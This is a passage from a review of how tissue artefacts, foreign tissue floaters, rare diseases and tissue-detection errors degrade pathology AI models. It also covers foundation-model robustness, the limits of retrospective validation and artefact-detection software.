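Many artefacts caused a small but statistically significant drop in the lung model's AUROC. The largest drops came from altered staining, folds, marker lines and uneven cutting, all of which change colour or contrast. The typical predicted probability changed little, but the probabilities became more scattered, so errors on some patches were larger than the small average loss suggests. Folds, staining and marker lines also reduced the kidney model's performance the most.

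The lung result probably understates the harm, because Wang and colleagues used slides from the same public archive that had supplied the model's training data and did not know which slides the model had been trained on. The control dataset in the prostate test showed that the model withstood every artefact better on its own training patches. Changes in AUROC were somewhat larger on the kidney slides, which were not used in training, though they varied between structures.

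In the kidney experiment, a simulated tear through part of one image changed the label of a whole region from tubules, the kidney's small ducts, to glomeruli, its filters. An artefact can therefore affect how a model classifies the intact tissue around it. The kidney model also had a "miscellaneous" class, which its training data had used for leftovers such as specks of stain. This class was available for other things that were not kidney, and the model sometimes assigned folds and marker lines to it, although it had not been trained to recognise folds.

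*S2potAE* (2026), a later simulation, found even smaller effects, but on a different kind of task. It tested a program that combines tissue images with measurements of gene activity. On one breast cancer dataset, the correlation between the program's output and the reference values fell from 0.244 on the original image to 0.241 with simulated folds, 0.220 with cracks and 0.212 with stain faults. The artefacts affected only the image, so the drop may have been limited by the gene measurements, which a diagnostic model that uses only the image doesn't have.

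### Adding another patient's tissue

All of these artefacts alter the patient's own tissue or cover it. Irmakci and colleagues instead left it untouched and added foreign patches, in experiments published as a preprint in 2023 and in the journal *Modern Pathology* in 2024. The team at Northwestern University built four whole-slide models:

- The first detects decidual arteriopathy, an abnormality of small blood vessels in the placental membranes associated with high blood pressure in pregnancy.
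- The second estimates the length of the pregnancy from the placenta's structure.
- The third tells three kinds of visible placental damage apart from one another and from normal tissue.
- The fourth detects cancer in prostate needle biopsies.

The team drew patches of foreign tissue at random from nine slides, one each of bladder tumour, blood, colon, fallopian tube, placenta, prostate, skin, small bowel and umbilical cord. They defined 10% contamination as 10 foreign patches for every 100 of the patient's.

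The first model's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, started at 0.74, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.88. Adding one patch of prostate tissue per hundred patches of placenta reduced it to 0.69, and adding ten reduced it to nearly 0.5, the level of guessing. Adding small bowel, fallopian tube or bladder caused false alarms, while adding blood, umbilical cord or prostate caused the model to miss disease.

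Before contamination, the pregnancy model was wrong by 1.66 weeks on average. The abstracts of the preprint and the journal version both give an average error of 2.371 weeks with 10% bladder tissue, but the preprint's results section gives that error at 5% and an error of 3.36 weeks at 10%. Either figure is a substantial error for a model meant to detect a placenta that has matured too early or too late. With 30% bladder tissue, the average error reached 6.87 weeks, yet R², a common measure of fit, fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. The contamination had lowered all the estimates by a similar amount and left their order almost unchanged, and R² as the team used it depends mainly on order.

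Added blood caused the third model to report intervillous thrombi that weren't there. These are clots in the spaces where the mother's blood circulates, and are one of the lesions the model is meant to detect. It wrongly put 4 cases in this class before contamination and an average of 26.5 with 20% added blood, mostly normal placentas. (Both abstracts call these errors false negatives, but the results describe false positives.) Laboratories often receive loose blood with a placenta and process it along with the tissue, and Irmakci and colleagues say it can easily make up a third of what is on the slide. Pathologists distinguish a true clot from loose blood by the clot's layered structure. Most of the other foreign tissues had little effect on this model.

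Without contamination, the prostate model gave false alarms on 20 of 314 benign biopsies (6%). Adding random bladder patches raised this to 51 (16%) at 10% contamination and 197 (63%) at 100%. When the bladder slide's ten patches with the highest attention weights were added to every benign biopsy, the model called 306 of 316 biopsies cancerous, a false-positive rate of 97%.

That last experiment shows how little tissue can overturn a result. The paper gives the total area of the ten patches as 0.033 mm², although the patch size and magnification it lists imply about 0.14 mm². Both areas are far smaller than a typical floater. The 97% figure is a worst case, because the team chose the patches for their effect on this particular model. The 16% figure is a better guide to what a random fragment of bladder tumour might do. The team tested only one slide of each tissue, so a different bladder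 slide might have given different results.

High attention to foreign patches did not reliably predict error. Umbilical cord was among the most heavily weighted tissues in the pregnancy model but caused no meaningful error.

The method does not reproduce real slides on which a fragment lies out of focus on top of the patient's tissue or shares a patch with it. The models' encoders were also trained on ordinary photographs rather than tissue images. An encoder trained on pathology slides might distinguish bladder from prostate better, but the pooling step would still have to give the bladder patches some weight.

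### How often foreign tissue reaches a slide

Irmakci and colleagues cite surveys that found contaminants on up to 3% of slides, with an average size of 1 mm². About 13% of the contaminants appeared to be tumour, and reviewers judged 0.4% to carry a high risk of misdiagnosis. A laboratory that makes a million slides a year would therefore produce up to 30,000 contaminated slides, including up to 120 with a high risk of misdiagnosis. Harm seems rarer still. In a review of 276 legal cases against pathologists for misdiagnosis between 2004 and 2010, only one involved a floater. Court cases undercount errors, though, because undiscovered mistakes don't lead to lawsuits.

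Some of this tissue may come from staining machines. Most laboratories dip racks of slides through a shared series of baths, where tissue from one patient's slide can float off and stick to another's. Cahill and Pearson (2012), in *Measurement of stainer bath contamination and evaluation of common mitigation strategies*, had 69 laboratories in six countries run blank slides through their machines with the last batch of the day. On average, 2.34% of a laboratory's blank slides picked up tissue. The highest rate at any laboratory was 36.4%, and 57% of laboratories had at least one contaminated blank. All the baths contained tissue fragments, from 3 to 3,018, and some fragments were malignant.

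The number of fragments was unrelated to how many slides a laboratory processed or how often it changed or filtered the fluids. An earlier study that Cahill and Pearson cite had found much more stray tissue in the staining baths than in the water bath, which is usually blamed. Cahill and Pearson both worked for Ventana Medical Systems, which makes staining equipment, and they suggest further research on staining slides individually, so they had a commercial interest in the finding. The blank slides are still direct evidence that tissue moves between patients' slides during staining.

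Cahill and Pearson also cite a College of American Pathologists survey that found foreign tissue on 1,653 of 57,083 slides (2.9%) and severe diagnostic difficulty on 0.1%. If that 0.1% refers to all the slides in the survey, that is 1,000 difficult slides per million, about eight times the estimate of 120. Both figures describe difficulty for pathologists, who learn to recognise floaters early in their training. An algorithm may have difficulty with floaters that are trivial for pathologists, such as a fragment of colon on a placenta slide.

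By a rough calculation, random contamination would cause only a small share of the prostate model's false positives. A floater of average size adds 10% to the tissue area of a biopsy core 10 mm long and 1 mm wide. In the prostate experiment, that amount of bladder tissue raised the false-positive rate by about 10 percentage points. If 3% of benign biopsies had such a floater, the model would produce about 3 more false positives per 1,000 benign biopsies, compared with the 64 it already produces on clean slides. The true number is probably lower, because most floaters are not bladder tumour.

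Contamination that results from how a laboratory works is a greater concern because it can affect a large share of slides in the same way. Examples include loose blood on placenta slides and tissue that a needle picks up on its way to the target. Irmakci and colleagues cite a pancreatic cancer model whose only false alarm in a test set of 34 slides came from stomach tissue the needle had passed through.

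### Whether every artefact matters

Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues conclude that any histological artefact can substantially reduce accuracy, and they add in their abstract that the loss depends on severity. Their data also show that artefacts do not always cause critical errors. Fingerprints reduced accuracy little more than turning the patch upside down did, moderate compression barely reduced it, and the model almost never mistook fat, muscle or nerves for tumour. In the foreign-tissue experiments, adding umbilical cord left the pregnancy estimates essentially unchanged.

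Even the weaker claim goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The prostate test covered one model and one cancer. It did not include tissue folds or report whole-slide results, and some conditions never caused a large drop in performance at any severity tested.

Even a small artefact can impair a model. One foreign patch per hundred degraded the arteriopathy model, and ten well-chosen patches made the prostate model fail. The amount of contamination on a slide is a poor guide to the risk. The same fragment of bladder tumour that made the prostate model fail had only a minor effect on the model for placental damage. A laboratory would have to test its own model on the artefacts and tissues it encounters.

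### Foundation models under stress

These experiments used networks from before pathology foundation models became common. Newer encoders were trained on many more slides, including many imperfect ones, so they may cope better. Research from 2025 and 2026 has tested this mainly for differences in stain, scanner and image quality.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined the features that ten foundation models compute. In most of the models, patches grouped more clearly by hospital than by tissue type. The features therefore strongly reflect how each laboratory prepares and scans its slides.

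That imprint does not necessarily lead to a wrong diagnosis, because the classifier that uses the features can learn to ignore it. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* (2026) tested seven AI models on soft-tissue tumours with deliberately varied staining and scanning. The foundation models UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN performed fairly well despite the variation, and did better when the training included a few slides with varied staining.

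Artefacts can mislead a model when they coincide with the diagnosis in the training data. In the training slides of a 2026 study of nerve-sheath tumours, *Foundation artificial intelligence models enable high-accuracy diagnostic differentiation of hybrid neurofibroma/schwannoma*, one type of tumour tended to have jagged "staircase" edges and another had leftover pen marks. The test slides had blur and scanning defects instead. The study identifies this mismatch as a key reason for the model's lower performance on the test slides. It did not test this explanation by adding or removing the artefacts, so other differences between the two sets may have contributed.

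*The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) is a larger study of simulated damage. It tests twelve foundation models and an older type of network on four datasets, with changes in noise, brightness, compression, staining, blur, rotation, cropping and zoom. It covers much of what the 2021 prostate test did, using current encoders, but does not include folds, tears or foreign tissue.

Other tests use artificial damage that does not occur in laboratories. *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025) tested models trained on both images and text by adding adversarial noise, for which software calculates the change to each pixel that most increases the model's error. The weakest noise had little effect, a medium level reduced accuracy by up to 14%, and the strongest reduced it by up to 20%. These results are useful as a stress test, but they are weak evidence about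 ordinary slides because dust and blur are not designed to defeat a model.

A model can also look robust in a blur test because it hardly uses the image. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about increasingly blurred tissue images, and some models' accuracy barely changed. Several models specially tuned for pathology still answered many questions correctly when the image was replaced with a blank one or a different slide, apparently by relying on clues in the wording of the questions and answers. A stress test therefore needs a condition in which the model should no longer be able to work out the right answer, to confirm that accuracy then drops sharply.

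None of these studies repeats Irmakci and colleagues' experiment on a foundation model, so it is still unknown how much attention a modern encoder and pooling network would give to a fragment of bladder tumour on a prostate slide.

### Training on poor slides

If an algorithm fails on artefacts because it was trained on clean slides, an obvious remedy is to add poor-quality slides to its training. Irmakci and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wright and colleagues in which training on images with artefacts made a model more robust to them without reducing its accuracy on clean images.

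Mayer, Gretser and colleagues (2022), in *How to learn with intentional mistakes*, tested the idea on real differences in slide quality. A pathologist graded 101 ovarian cancer slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas as good, medium or poor, by features such as staining and contrast, though all were good enough for diagnosis. Slides from site A were mostly of high quality, and those from site B tended to be worse. The team trained networks on slides from one site or both to separate cancerous from non-cancerous patches, then tested them on patients left out of training.

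| Training slides | Median accuracy on site A (higher quality) | Median accuracy on site B (lower quality) |
|---|---|---|
| Site A only | 96.2% | 82.2% |
| Site B only | 95.3% | 92.4% |
| Both sites | 96.6% | 93.2% |

Networks trained only on the better slides lost 14 percentage points on the worse ones, while networks trained on the worse slides, from site B, did well on both. Part of the second group's advantage on site B must come from having been trained on that site's colours and patients. The pattern remained when the team standardised the colours. But on a third set of slides, from Frankfurt, which neither group had been trained on, training on site B gave almost no advantage (89.7% against 89.4%). The Frankfurt slides were mostly good or medium quality, so training on poor slides had little chance to help.

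Compression did not explain the gap. Site A's images were more heavily compressed than site B's, and the networks still did better on them.

Mayer and colleagues also tested a method for developers who have only good slides. Their NoisyEnsembles are groups of fifteen networks that vote on each patch, trained with some deliberately wrong labels but unaltered images. The wrong labels make the networks differ more from one another and seem to keep them from fitting the clean slides too closely. With up to 15% wrong labels, groups trained on site A gained about 7 percentage points on site B's slides and lost less than 2 on slides of familiar quality. The gain disappeared if a patient contributed both cancerous and healthy patches to the training. Training on site B's real slides produced a larger gain, about 10 points, so deliberate mislabelling looks like a fallback for developers who cannot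 get poor slides.

The team also tried accepting an answer only if all fifteen networks agreed. Accuracy then approached 100% on most of the test sets, but more than half of the patches got no answer. Removing poor patches beforehand with quality-control software brought almost no improvement.

These remedies are harder to apply to foundation models. Most training methods against stain variation assume that developers train their own encoder, as *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology models* (2026) points out. Few institutions have the slides and computers to train a foundation model, so most developers use an existing one as it is. One option is to fine-tune it, which means giving it a shorter round of extra training. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) does this with ten models and checks whether patches with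 similar features share a tissue type or merely a hospital. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports gains across several models from a related approach. Both papers address differences between laboratories and scanners, but neither tests folds or floaters.

The remedy for foreign tissue is still a proposal. Irmakci and colleagues suggest that training against the riskiest contaminants may reduce their effect. They doubt that a separate program could screen slides for contaminants first, because it would have to recognise every tissue in every state of disease without discarding unusual forms of the disease in question. They argue that a program that good would make the single-purpose model unnecessary. Their objection to a universal screener is strong, but it applies less to a detector for a few expected tissues.

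## Studies of missed tissue and rare disease on unaltered slides

Adding an artefact to an image shows how much damage it can do, but little about how often algorithms fail on ordinary slides. To measure that, researchers run the algorithm on unaltered slides and compare its answers with the pathologists' reports. Boman and colleagues did this for tissue detection, the first step in the prostate grading system described earlier. They knew of no previous study that had traced how errors at this step affect the final diagnosis.

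### One grading model, two ways of finding tissue

The team expected tissue detection to become the weakest step as grading models improved. To test this, they ran one grading model twice on slides from twelve collections, detecting tissue first by thresholding with the same settings for every slide, and then with a neural network.

The network was trained on 33,823 slide images. Nearly all of their tissue outlines came straight from the thresholding method, and people had corrected only 54 by hand. The network's worst errors were still milder than those of thresholding. On a separate set of carefully checked outlines, both methods found about 98% of the tissue on average. The network found 47% to 72% of the tissue on its five worst slides, compared with 23% to 43% for thresholding on its own five worst. The checked outlines also came from thresholding, with settings adjusted for each slide,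 so the comparison if anything favoured thresholding.

Sometimes a method found no tissue at all:

| Collection | Slide images | No tissue found by thresholding | No tissue found by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 14,907 | 7 | 1 |
| Łódź, Poland | 2,435 | 87 | 8 |
| Synlab, Switzerland | 2,429 | 30 | 14 |
| Nine others together | 7,501 | 14 | 1 |
| Total | 27,272 | 138 (0.51%) | 24 (0.09%) |

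Both methods failed on 22 of these images. Thresholding failed on 3.6% of the Łódź images but only 0.05% of the Stockholm ones. Most of the slides used to train the network and choose the threshold settings came from Stockholm. A new hospital that relied on the overall failure rate of 0.51% could therefore have seven times as many failures as it expected.

### Why average accuracy did not change

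The team excluded the 140 images on which either method found nothing and compared the grades on the rest. The model gives each slide an ISUP grade, which groups Gleason scores into five levels from 1 (least aggressive) to 5. Benign tissue counts as 0.

Switching the tissue-detection method changed the model's grade on 163 of 11,350 slides that pathologists had graded individually. Of these 163 slides, 120 were malignant, or 3.5% of the 3,459 malignant slides. Among those 120, the model was right only with thresholding on 44, right only with the network on 45, and wrong with both on 31.

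A laboratory that switched from thresholding to the network would thus correct 45 grades and make 44 correct ones wrong. The net gain is one slide in 3,459, or 0.03 percentage points, which is too small to notice in a summary of accuracy, even though the choice of method decided whether the grade was right for 89 slides.

The team measured agreement with the pathologists mainly by quadratically weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so calling a grade 3 cancer benign counts nine times as much as calling it grade 2. Even with this weighting, a few serious errors among thousands of slides have little effect on kappa.

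In every collection, the confidence intervals for the two methods overlapped, and the team concluded that the methods did not differ greatly overall. Checking for overlap is a fairly insensitive test. Both methods ran on the same slides, so a slide-by-slide comparison could have detected smaller differences. On 505 slides from France, kappa was 0.86 with the network and 0.72 with thresholding, and the intervals only just overlapped. Specificity on those slides was 94.3% with the network and 91.6% with thresholding, so thresholding produced about ten more false alarms.

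The data did not confirm the original hypothesis, and an older, less consistent grading model gave the same result. Not all 120 changes reflect missed tissue. In some cases the two outlines were almost identical, and the grade changed because a few patches at the edge of the tissue fell on different sides of the 10% cut-off for inclusion. These cases are better evidence of how easily the grading model changes its answer than of how well tissue detection works.

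### Why a partly missed slide is more dangerous than an empty one

If the first step finds no tissue, the grading model has no patches and cannot produce a grade. The software can report an error, and the laboratory can rescan the slide or outline the tissue by hand. This takes time, but the failure is hard to overlook.

The model still grades a slide when the software finds only some of the tissue. Boman and colleagues show four examples, all cancers of grade 2 or 3. On three of them, thresholding missed a large piece of tissue and the model classified the slide as benign. With the network's outline, the model graded two of these three correctly. The fourth slide had unusually pale tissue that both methods detected poorly. Thresholding missed an entire piece, but the grade was still correct. The network found only scattered chunks, and the grade was one step too low. Missing tissue does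 not always cause an error, because the remaining pieces may contain the same cancer.

Thresholding had marked debris as tissue on one slide that the model classified as benign. On another, it had found a small piece of tissue but missed a much larger one beside it. A simple check for empty slides would not have caught either error, because the software had marked something as tissue on both slides.

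The team thinks each of the four errors would probably go unnoticed in a clinic unless the software flagged doubtful outlines or let the pathologist see them. They recommend displaying the outline over the slide. A pathologist could then quickly notice a whole piece of tissue outside it, but only if they looked at the slide.

### Why tests on common findings overstate safety

Even when all the tissue reaches the algorithm, it may show a disease missing from the training data. Researchers at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, collected stomach and colon biopsies to develop a detector for unfamiliar tissue. According to *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (2024), ten findings made up about 90% of the cases, and the other 10% contained 56 different diseases.

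| Group | Stomach slides | Colon slides |
|---|---|---|
| The ten frequent findings | 961 | 1,012 |
| Malignant tumours | 60 | 31 |
| Other tumours, polyps and precancerous growths | 22 | 9 |
| Infrequent inflammation | 12 | 52 |
| Other infrequent findings | 6 | 8 |

The ten frequent findings are all non-cancerous: normal tissue, several kinds of gastritis, hyperplastic polyps, sessile serrated lesions and low-grade adenomas. All 91 slides with malignant tumours belong to the long tail, the many infrequent diagnoses.

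Suppose a program is right on 98% of the common findings and wrong on everything else, including every cancer. Its accuracy would be 98% on a test set of common findings. On the full mixture, where common findings make up 90% of cases, its accuracy would be 0.90 × 98%, or about 88%. That looks mediocre but not alarming, even though the program would have missed every cancer.

The 90% figure applies to this collection and is not an exact frequency in routine work. Of the 200 slides with infrequent findings, 74 came from archives going back to 2000, whereas the common ones came from 2020 and 2021. Without the archive slides, infrequent findings would make up 6% of the collection. With so few examples among ordinary slides, the problem would be harder to notice.

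Adding a few slides of a rare disease to a test gives only limited evidence of how often a program misses that disease. The stomach slides include 19 malignant diagnoses, nine of which have only one slide each. If a program's true miss rate for a disease is *p*, the chance that it misses none of *n* slides is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a perfect score.

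| Slides tested, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 109 | 2.7% |

The last row matches the test in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, in which a prostate program found all 109 malignant slides in a set of 150, while the pathologists' consensus missed two. This is good evidence that the program detects the cancers that were common in the test set. But a variant that accounts for 1% of prostate cancers would appear on about one of 109 malignant slides on average, and about a third of such test sets would not contain it.

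Researchers who compare models often set a minimum number of cases, because an accuracy based on only three cases is statistically unreliable. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* compared 19 foundation models and included only tasks with at least ten cases in each category. Applying the same rule to the Charité slides would leave only five of the infrequent diagnoses.

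### Rare and deceptive growths in the prostate

Developers of prostate models have often left unusual tumours out of their tests. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Improving Gleason Scoring* (2018), an early example, excluded small cell, mucinous, ductal and basal cell carcinomas. Pathologists cannot give these tumours a Gleason grade in the usual way, but a laboratory could exclude them only after diagnosing them, and diagnosis is what the software is supposed to help with.

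In their plan for the grading model, *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025) give more detail on the two collections that Boman and colleagues set aside as ungradable. They list 136 slides from Aquesta Uropathology in Brisbane and 146 from Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. Most of the labels describe benign tissue that can be mistaken for cancer. The largest groups are atrophy (shrunken glands), adenosis (crowded small glands) and basal cell hyperplasia (an overgrowth of the cells lining the glands' outer edge). Some describe normal structures, such as the seminal vesicles, that a needle can hit by accident.

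Only 57 of the labels describe cancers: 28 are for pseudohyperplastic cancer, which looks like benign enlargement, 19 for foamy gland cancer, 6 for cancer that resembles atrophy and 4 for small cell cancer. Pathologists can grade some of these tumours, and the 2018 study graded the foamy and pseudohyperplastic ones. The two collections therefore mainly test whether a model can tell benign tissue that looks like cancer from ordinary cancer that looks benign. They contain little disease of an altogether different kind, and the labels include no lymphomas, sarcomas or metastases from other organs. Even if a model detected the cancer on all four small cell slides, its true miss rate for that cancer could plausibly be about 50%.

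Published results on difficult tissue are favourable but not specific. Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models*, tested the grading model on more than 100,000 biopsies from 7,342 patients. They report in the abstract that extensive training on prostate slides "markedly reduced" the misdiagnosis of challenging morphologies, compared with two foundation models. In Karolinska Institutet's *Thesis on clinically reliable AI for prostate cancer pathology*, an interview on the university's news site, Mulliqi says that the group's models work well on rare tissue types. Neither statement includes a miss rate. "Challenging morphologies" can also include benign tissue such as adenosis, so a model could reduce misdiagnosis by raising fewer false alarms on that tissue and still miss as many unusual cancers.

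### What reviews of individual errors found

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*, pathologists reviewed 22 slides that a prostate model had classified as benign but the original reports had recorded as cancer. (Immunohistochemistry stains particular proteins with antibodies, which helps to settle doubtful cases.) On 18 slides, the suspicious area contained at most a minimal, low-grade cancer. One slide probably showed ductal adenocarcinoma, a rare variant that the 2018 study had excluded.

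The remaining three were high-grade cancers, which two pathologists confirmed without knowing the model's answer. All three slides had substantial crushing and folds that partly hid the tumour. The cancers also looked unusual for the prostate, and the pathologists who first diagnosed them had ordered a stain for prostate-specific antigen to check that they came from there. The most serious errors thus involved both artefacts and an unfamiliar appearance. The review cannot separate the two causes because it had no clean sections of the same tumours on which to test the model.

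The three slides with large cancers make up 14% of the 22 misses but probably account for most of the potential harm. Evans and Snead raised this problem when they objected to counting every false negative equally. The total alone would have made the prostate model look somewhat too cautious about calling tiny cancers, and only the slide-by-slide review revealed those three.

False alarms have a more regular pattern. In *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection*, most came from well-known benign look-alikes and dense inflammation, such as granulomatous prostatitis. The pathologists considered most of these alerts useful because the areas deserved a closer look or a special stain. The algorithm also missed tumour on some slides, but this did not change the overall diagnosis in any case because it found tumour in other cores from the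 same patients.

A change in the type of specimen can cause similar errors. *Generalizability of a biopsy-trained artificial intelligence algorithm to TURP and HoLEP specimens* applied a model trained on needle biopsies to tissue from two operations for an enlarged prostate. TURP shaves tissue away with a heated loop, and HoLEP cuts it out with a laser. The model raised false alarms on crowded benign glands, basal cell hyperplasia, burnt tissue and torn stroma, particularly in the HoLEP specimens. It missed two cancers, both small and low-grade. The disease was the same as in training, but benign tissue that a needle rarely collects, or that heat had damaged, still caused false alarms.

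### Whether pretraining on more slides narrows the gap

Foundation models might cope better with rare disease because their pretraining needs no diagnoses, so it can include rare tumours that nobody has labelled. If the resulting features separate an unusual tumour from normal tissue, a classifier may need only a few labelled examples, or perhaps none, to recognise it.

Virchow, a foundation model released in 2024, is the best-known test of this idea for cancer detection. Its developers pretrained it on about 1.5 million slides and used it to build one detector for many organs. The review *The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and “copilots” in cancer pathology* reports that the detector achieved an AUROC of 0.95 on 6,142 specimens covering nine common and seven rare cancers.

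That figure combines common and rare cancers. If each cancer is compared with the same benign specimens, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the individual cancers, weighted by the number of specimens of each. If rare cancers made up a tenth of the cancer specimens and the detector reached only 0.80 on them, an AUROC of 0.967 on the common cancers would still bring the overall figure to 0.95. These numbers are invented, and Virchow may well do much better on rare cancers, but only separate results can show whether it does. Results for each cancer would be best, because a combined figure for the seven rare types can obscure a poor result on one of them as easily as a figure for all sixteen types can.

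Direct comparisons on prostate slides show no clear advantage from larger pretraining. Mulliqi and colleagues found that foundation models helped when labelled slides were scarce. Once there were enough, a model trained for that one task did as well or better. Foundation models might therefore still help with rare diseases, which have few labelled slides. But the study's result on challenging morphologies is evidence against this, at least for look-alikes within one organ.

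*Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) made a similar comparison on archived slides. The foundation models were usually more sensitive to cancer but less specific than the task-specific model. In one of the two datasets, they had higher sensitivity in thirteen of fourteen regions. Their results also varied more with the age of the slides. Higher sensitivity is useful in a safety check, but some of it may reflect only a lower effective threshold, which would make any model more sensitive while producing more false alarms.

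Those false alarms can be extreme. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) reviewed serious errors on slides from the Middle East. On at least four slides that both pathologists called benign, a model built on the foundation model UNI gave a Gleason score of 5+5, the most aggressive possible. A second model, built on Virchow2 (Virchow's successor), and a task-specific model both called the same slides benign. Two foundation models can therefore fail on different slides, so success with one is weak evidence that the other will succeed.

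Atypical breast lesions, which lie between benign and malignant, remain difficult for more recent encoders. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) tested Virchow2, H-optimus-1, Prov-GigaPath and UNI2. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.75 to 0.84 at separating atypical lesions from all other tissue and 0.87 to 0.96 at separating benign lesions from the rest. They scored 0.91 to 1.00 at telling cancer confined to the milk ducts from cancer that had spread beyond them. Part of this gap may remain with any encoder, because pathologists disagree about where atypia begins and the labels reflect that disagreement.

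### Detecting a cancer and naming it

A detector like Virchow's only has to decide whether a specimen contains cancer. Many cancers share enlarged, irregular nuclei, frequent cell division and a loss of the tissue's normal arrangement. A model that has learned these features from common tumours may recognise them in a tumour type that was absent from its training data. It is more likely to fail on cancers that lack them, such as pseudohyperplastic prostate cancer, which has large, orderly glands much like benign ones.

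Naming a cancer is harder than detecting it because a model can name only the types it was trained to recognise. The Charité paper, *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, cites a test in which Dolezal and colleagues gave slides of cancers from outside the lung to a network trained to tell two types of lung cancer apart. The network chose one of the two lung cancers with high confidence on 21.5% of the slides. A study of cancer detection would count these answers as correct, since every slide contained cancer, but a study of diagnosis would count them as wrong.

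The harm from a wrong label depends on how the program is used. If a prostate model gives a lymphoma the highest Gleason grade, the grade is meaningless, but the slide will probably get the attention of a pathologist, who can then correct the diagnosis with special stains. To be safe, a program that only sorts slides by urgency therefore mostly needs to detect that something is abnormal. A program that writes part of the report must also avoid naming the wrong disease, because lymphoma and prostate carcinoma need different treatments.

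It is not always clear which task a published accuracy figure measures. "Performance on rare cancers" could mean finding any malignancy in a specimen with a rare tumour, or choosing the right tumour from a list that includes it. Neither task covers a tumour missing from the list, for which the model should withhold a diagnosis.

### Errors that nobody rechecked

All of these studies are retrospective. They compare an algorithm's output with diagnoses that pathologists had already made, so they can find only errors where the algorithm and the pathologists disagreed.

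In an invented example, pathologists report 1,000 slides as benign but overlook cancer in 10 of them. An algorithm flags 2 of the 10 and misses the other 8. When its results are compared with the reports, the 2 flagged cancers count as false alarms and the 8 missed cancers count as correct answers. Researchers then review the disagreements, recognise the 2 cancers and credit them to the algorithm. Its measured accuracy rises, although it missed 80% of the overlooked cancers. The researchers have no reason to review the other 8 slides, because the algorithm's results match the reports.

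In *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection*, the algorithm identified at least 13 slides with tumour that pathologists had missed at first. This is a benefit of the software, but it also shows that the reports used as the standard contain errors. The number of tumours that both missed is unknown. It may be relatively high for rare diseases and for slides with artefacts, because a fold or an odd-looking tumour can mislead both pathologists and software.

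The reference diagnoses often depend on one person. In the data described by Mulliqi and colleagues, one pathologist graded all 36,848 slides in the Stockholm collection, and most of the other collections also had one reader per slide. The Stockholm pathologist is highly experienced and has agreed well with other experts in several studies, and using one reader keeps the standard consistent. But any tumour type this reader tends to overlook would be missing from both the training and test labels.

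Special stains provide a partial check on benign diagnoses, but pathologists order them mainly when they are already in doubt. Stains supported 132 of 736 benign diagnoses (18%) in the Stavanger test slides and 120 of 1,575 (8%) in the Swiss collection. A cancer that looked convincingly benign on the routine stain would most likely be among the diagnoses made without special stains.

Unaltered slides are not necessarily a fair sample of a laboratory's output. The same protocol excludes first cuts that the pathologist found unsuitable for diagnosis, slides with pen marks that hide much of the tissue or spoil the focus, and samples that turned out not to be prostate. If a slide had several scans from one machine, the researchers kept only the latest, assuming that the earlier ones had faults such as poor focus. Each exclusion is reasonable in a study of grading, but together they remove many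 of the slides on which artefacts or foreign tissue would cause the most trouble. A program running automatically in a clinic would receive those slides before anyone had decided to replace them.

Researchers could measure the errors that pathologists and algorithms share by taking a random sample of slides that both called benign and rechecking them with fresh sections and special stains. This would be expensive because such errors are presumably rare. If one in 1,000 of these slides contained an overlooked cancer, researchers would have to recheck about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They would need many more to learn whether rare tumours or damaged slides account for a disproportionate share of the errors.

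## Tests of software that finds artefacts before the diagnosis

A clinic can protect a diagnostic algorithm from damaged slides by first running a separate program that finds the artefacts and masks them, so the algorithm skips those areas. Older programs of this kind apply fixed rules about colour and sharpness, while newer ones are neural networks trained on examples. However, masking also makes the algorithm skip any disease in the damaged tissue.

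### Measuring colour and sharpness

A hand-designed detector relies on a visible property of the artefact. Folds are darker and more strongly coloured than the tissue around them, so a fold detector converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into brightness and saturation (the strength of the colour), then marks pixels with brightness below one cut-off and saturation above another. A blur detector measures how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. Nuclei in focus have crisp edges, so tissue with few abrupt changes is probably out of focus.

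In *Equipping computational pathology systems with artifact processing pipelines*, Kanwal, Khoraminia and colleagues (2024) review many such methods, including a blur detector that combined 44 measurements. They warn that colour rules can fail badly on slides from other laboratories. A cut-off that separates folds from flat tissue in one laboratory may mark flat tissue as folded in another that stains more darkly.

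HistoQC, an open-source program published in 2019, combines measurements of this kind with simple trained classifiers. It looks for air bubbles, slide edges, blur and pen marks, and helps staff pick out slides whose colours differ from the rest of a collection. Jurgas, Wodzinski and colleagues (2024), in *Improving quality control of whole slide images by explicit artifact augmentation*, note that its documentation recommends a magnification of 1.25×. At that magnification, one pixel covers about 8 micrometres, roughly the width of a nucleus, so fine defects are not visible.

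### Training networks to recognise artefacts

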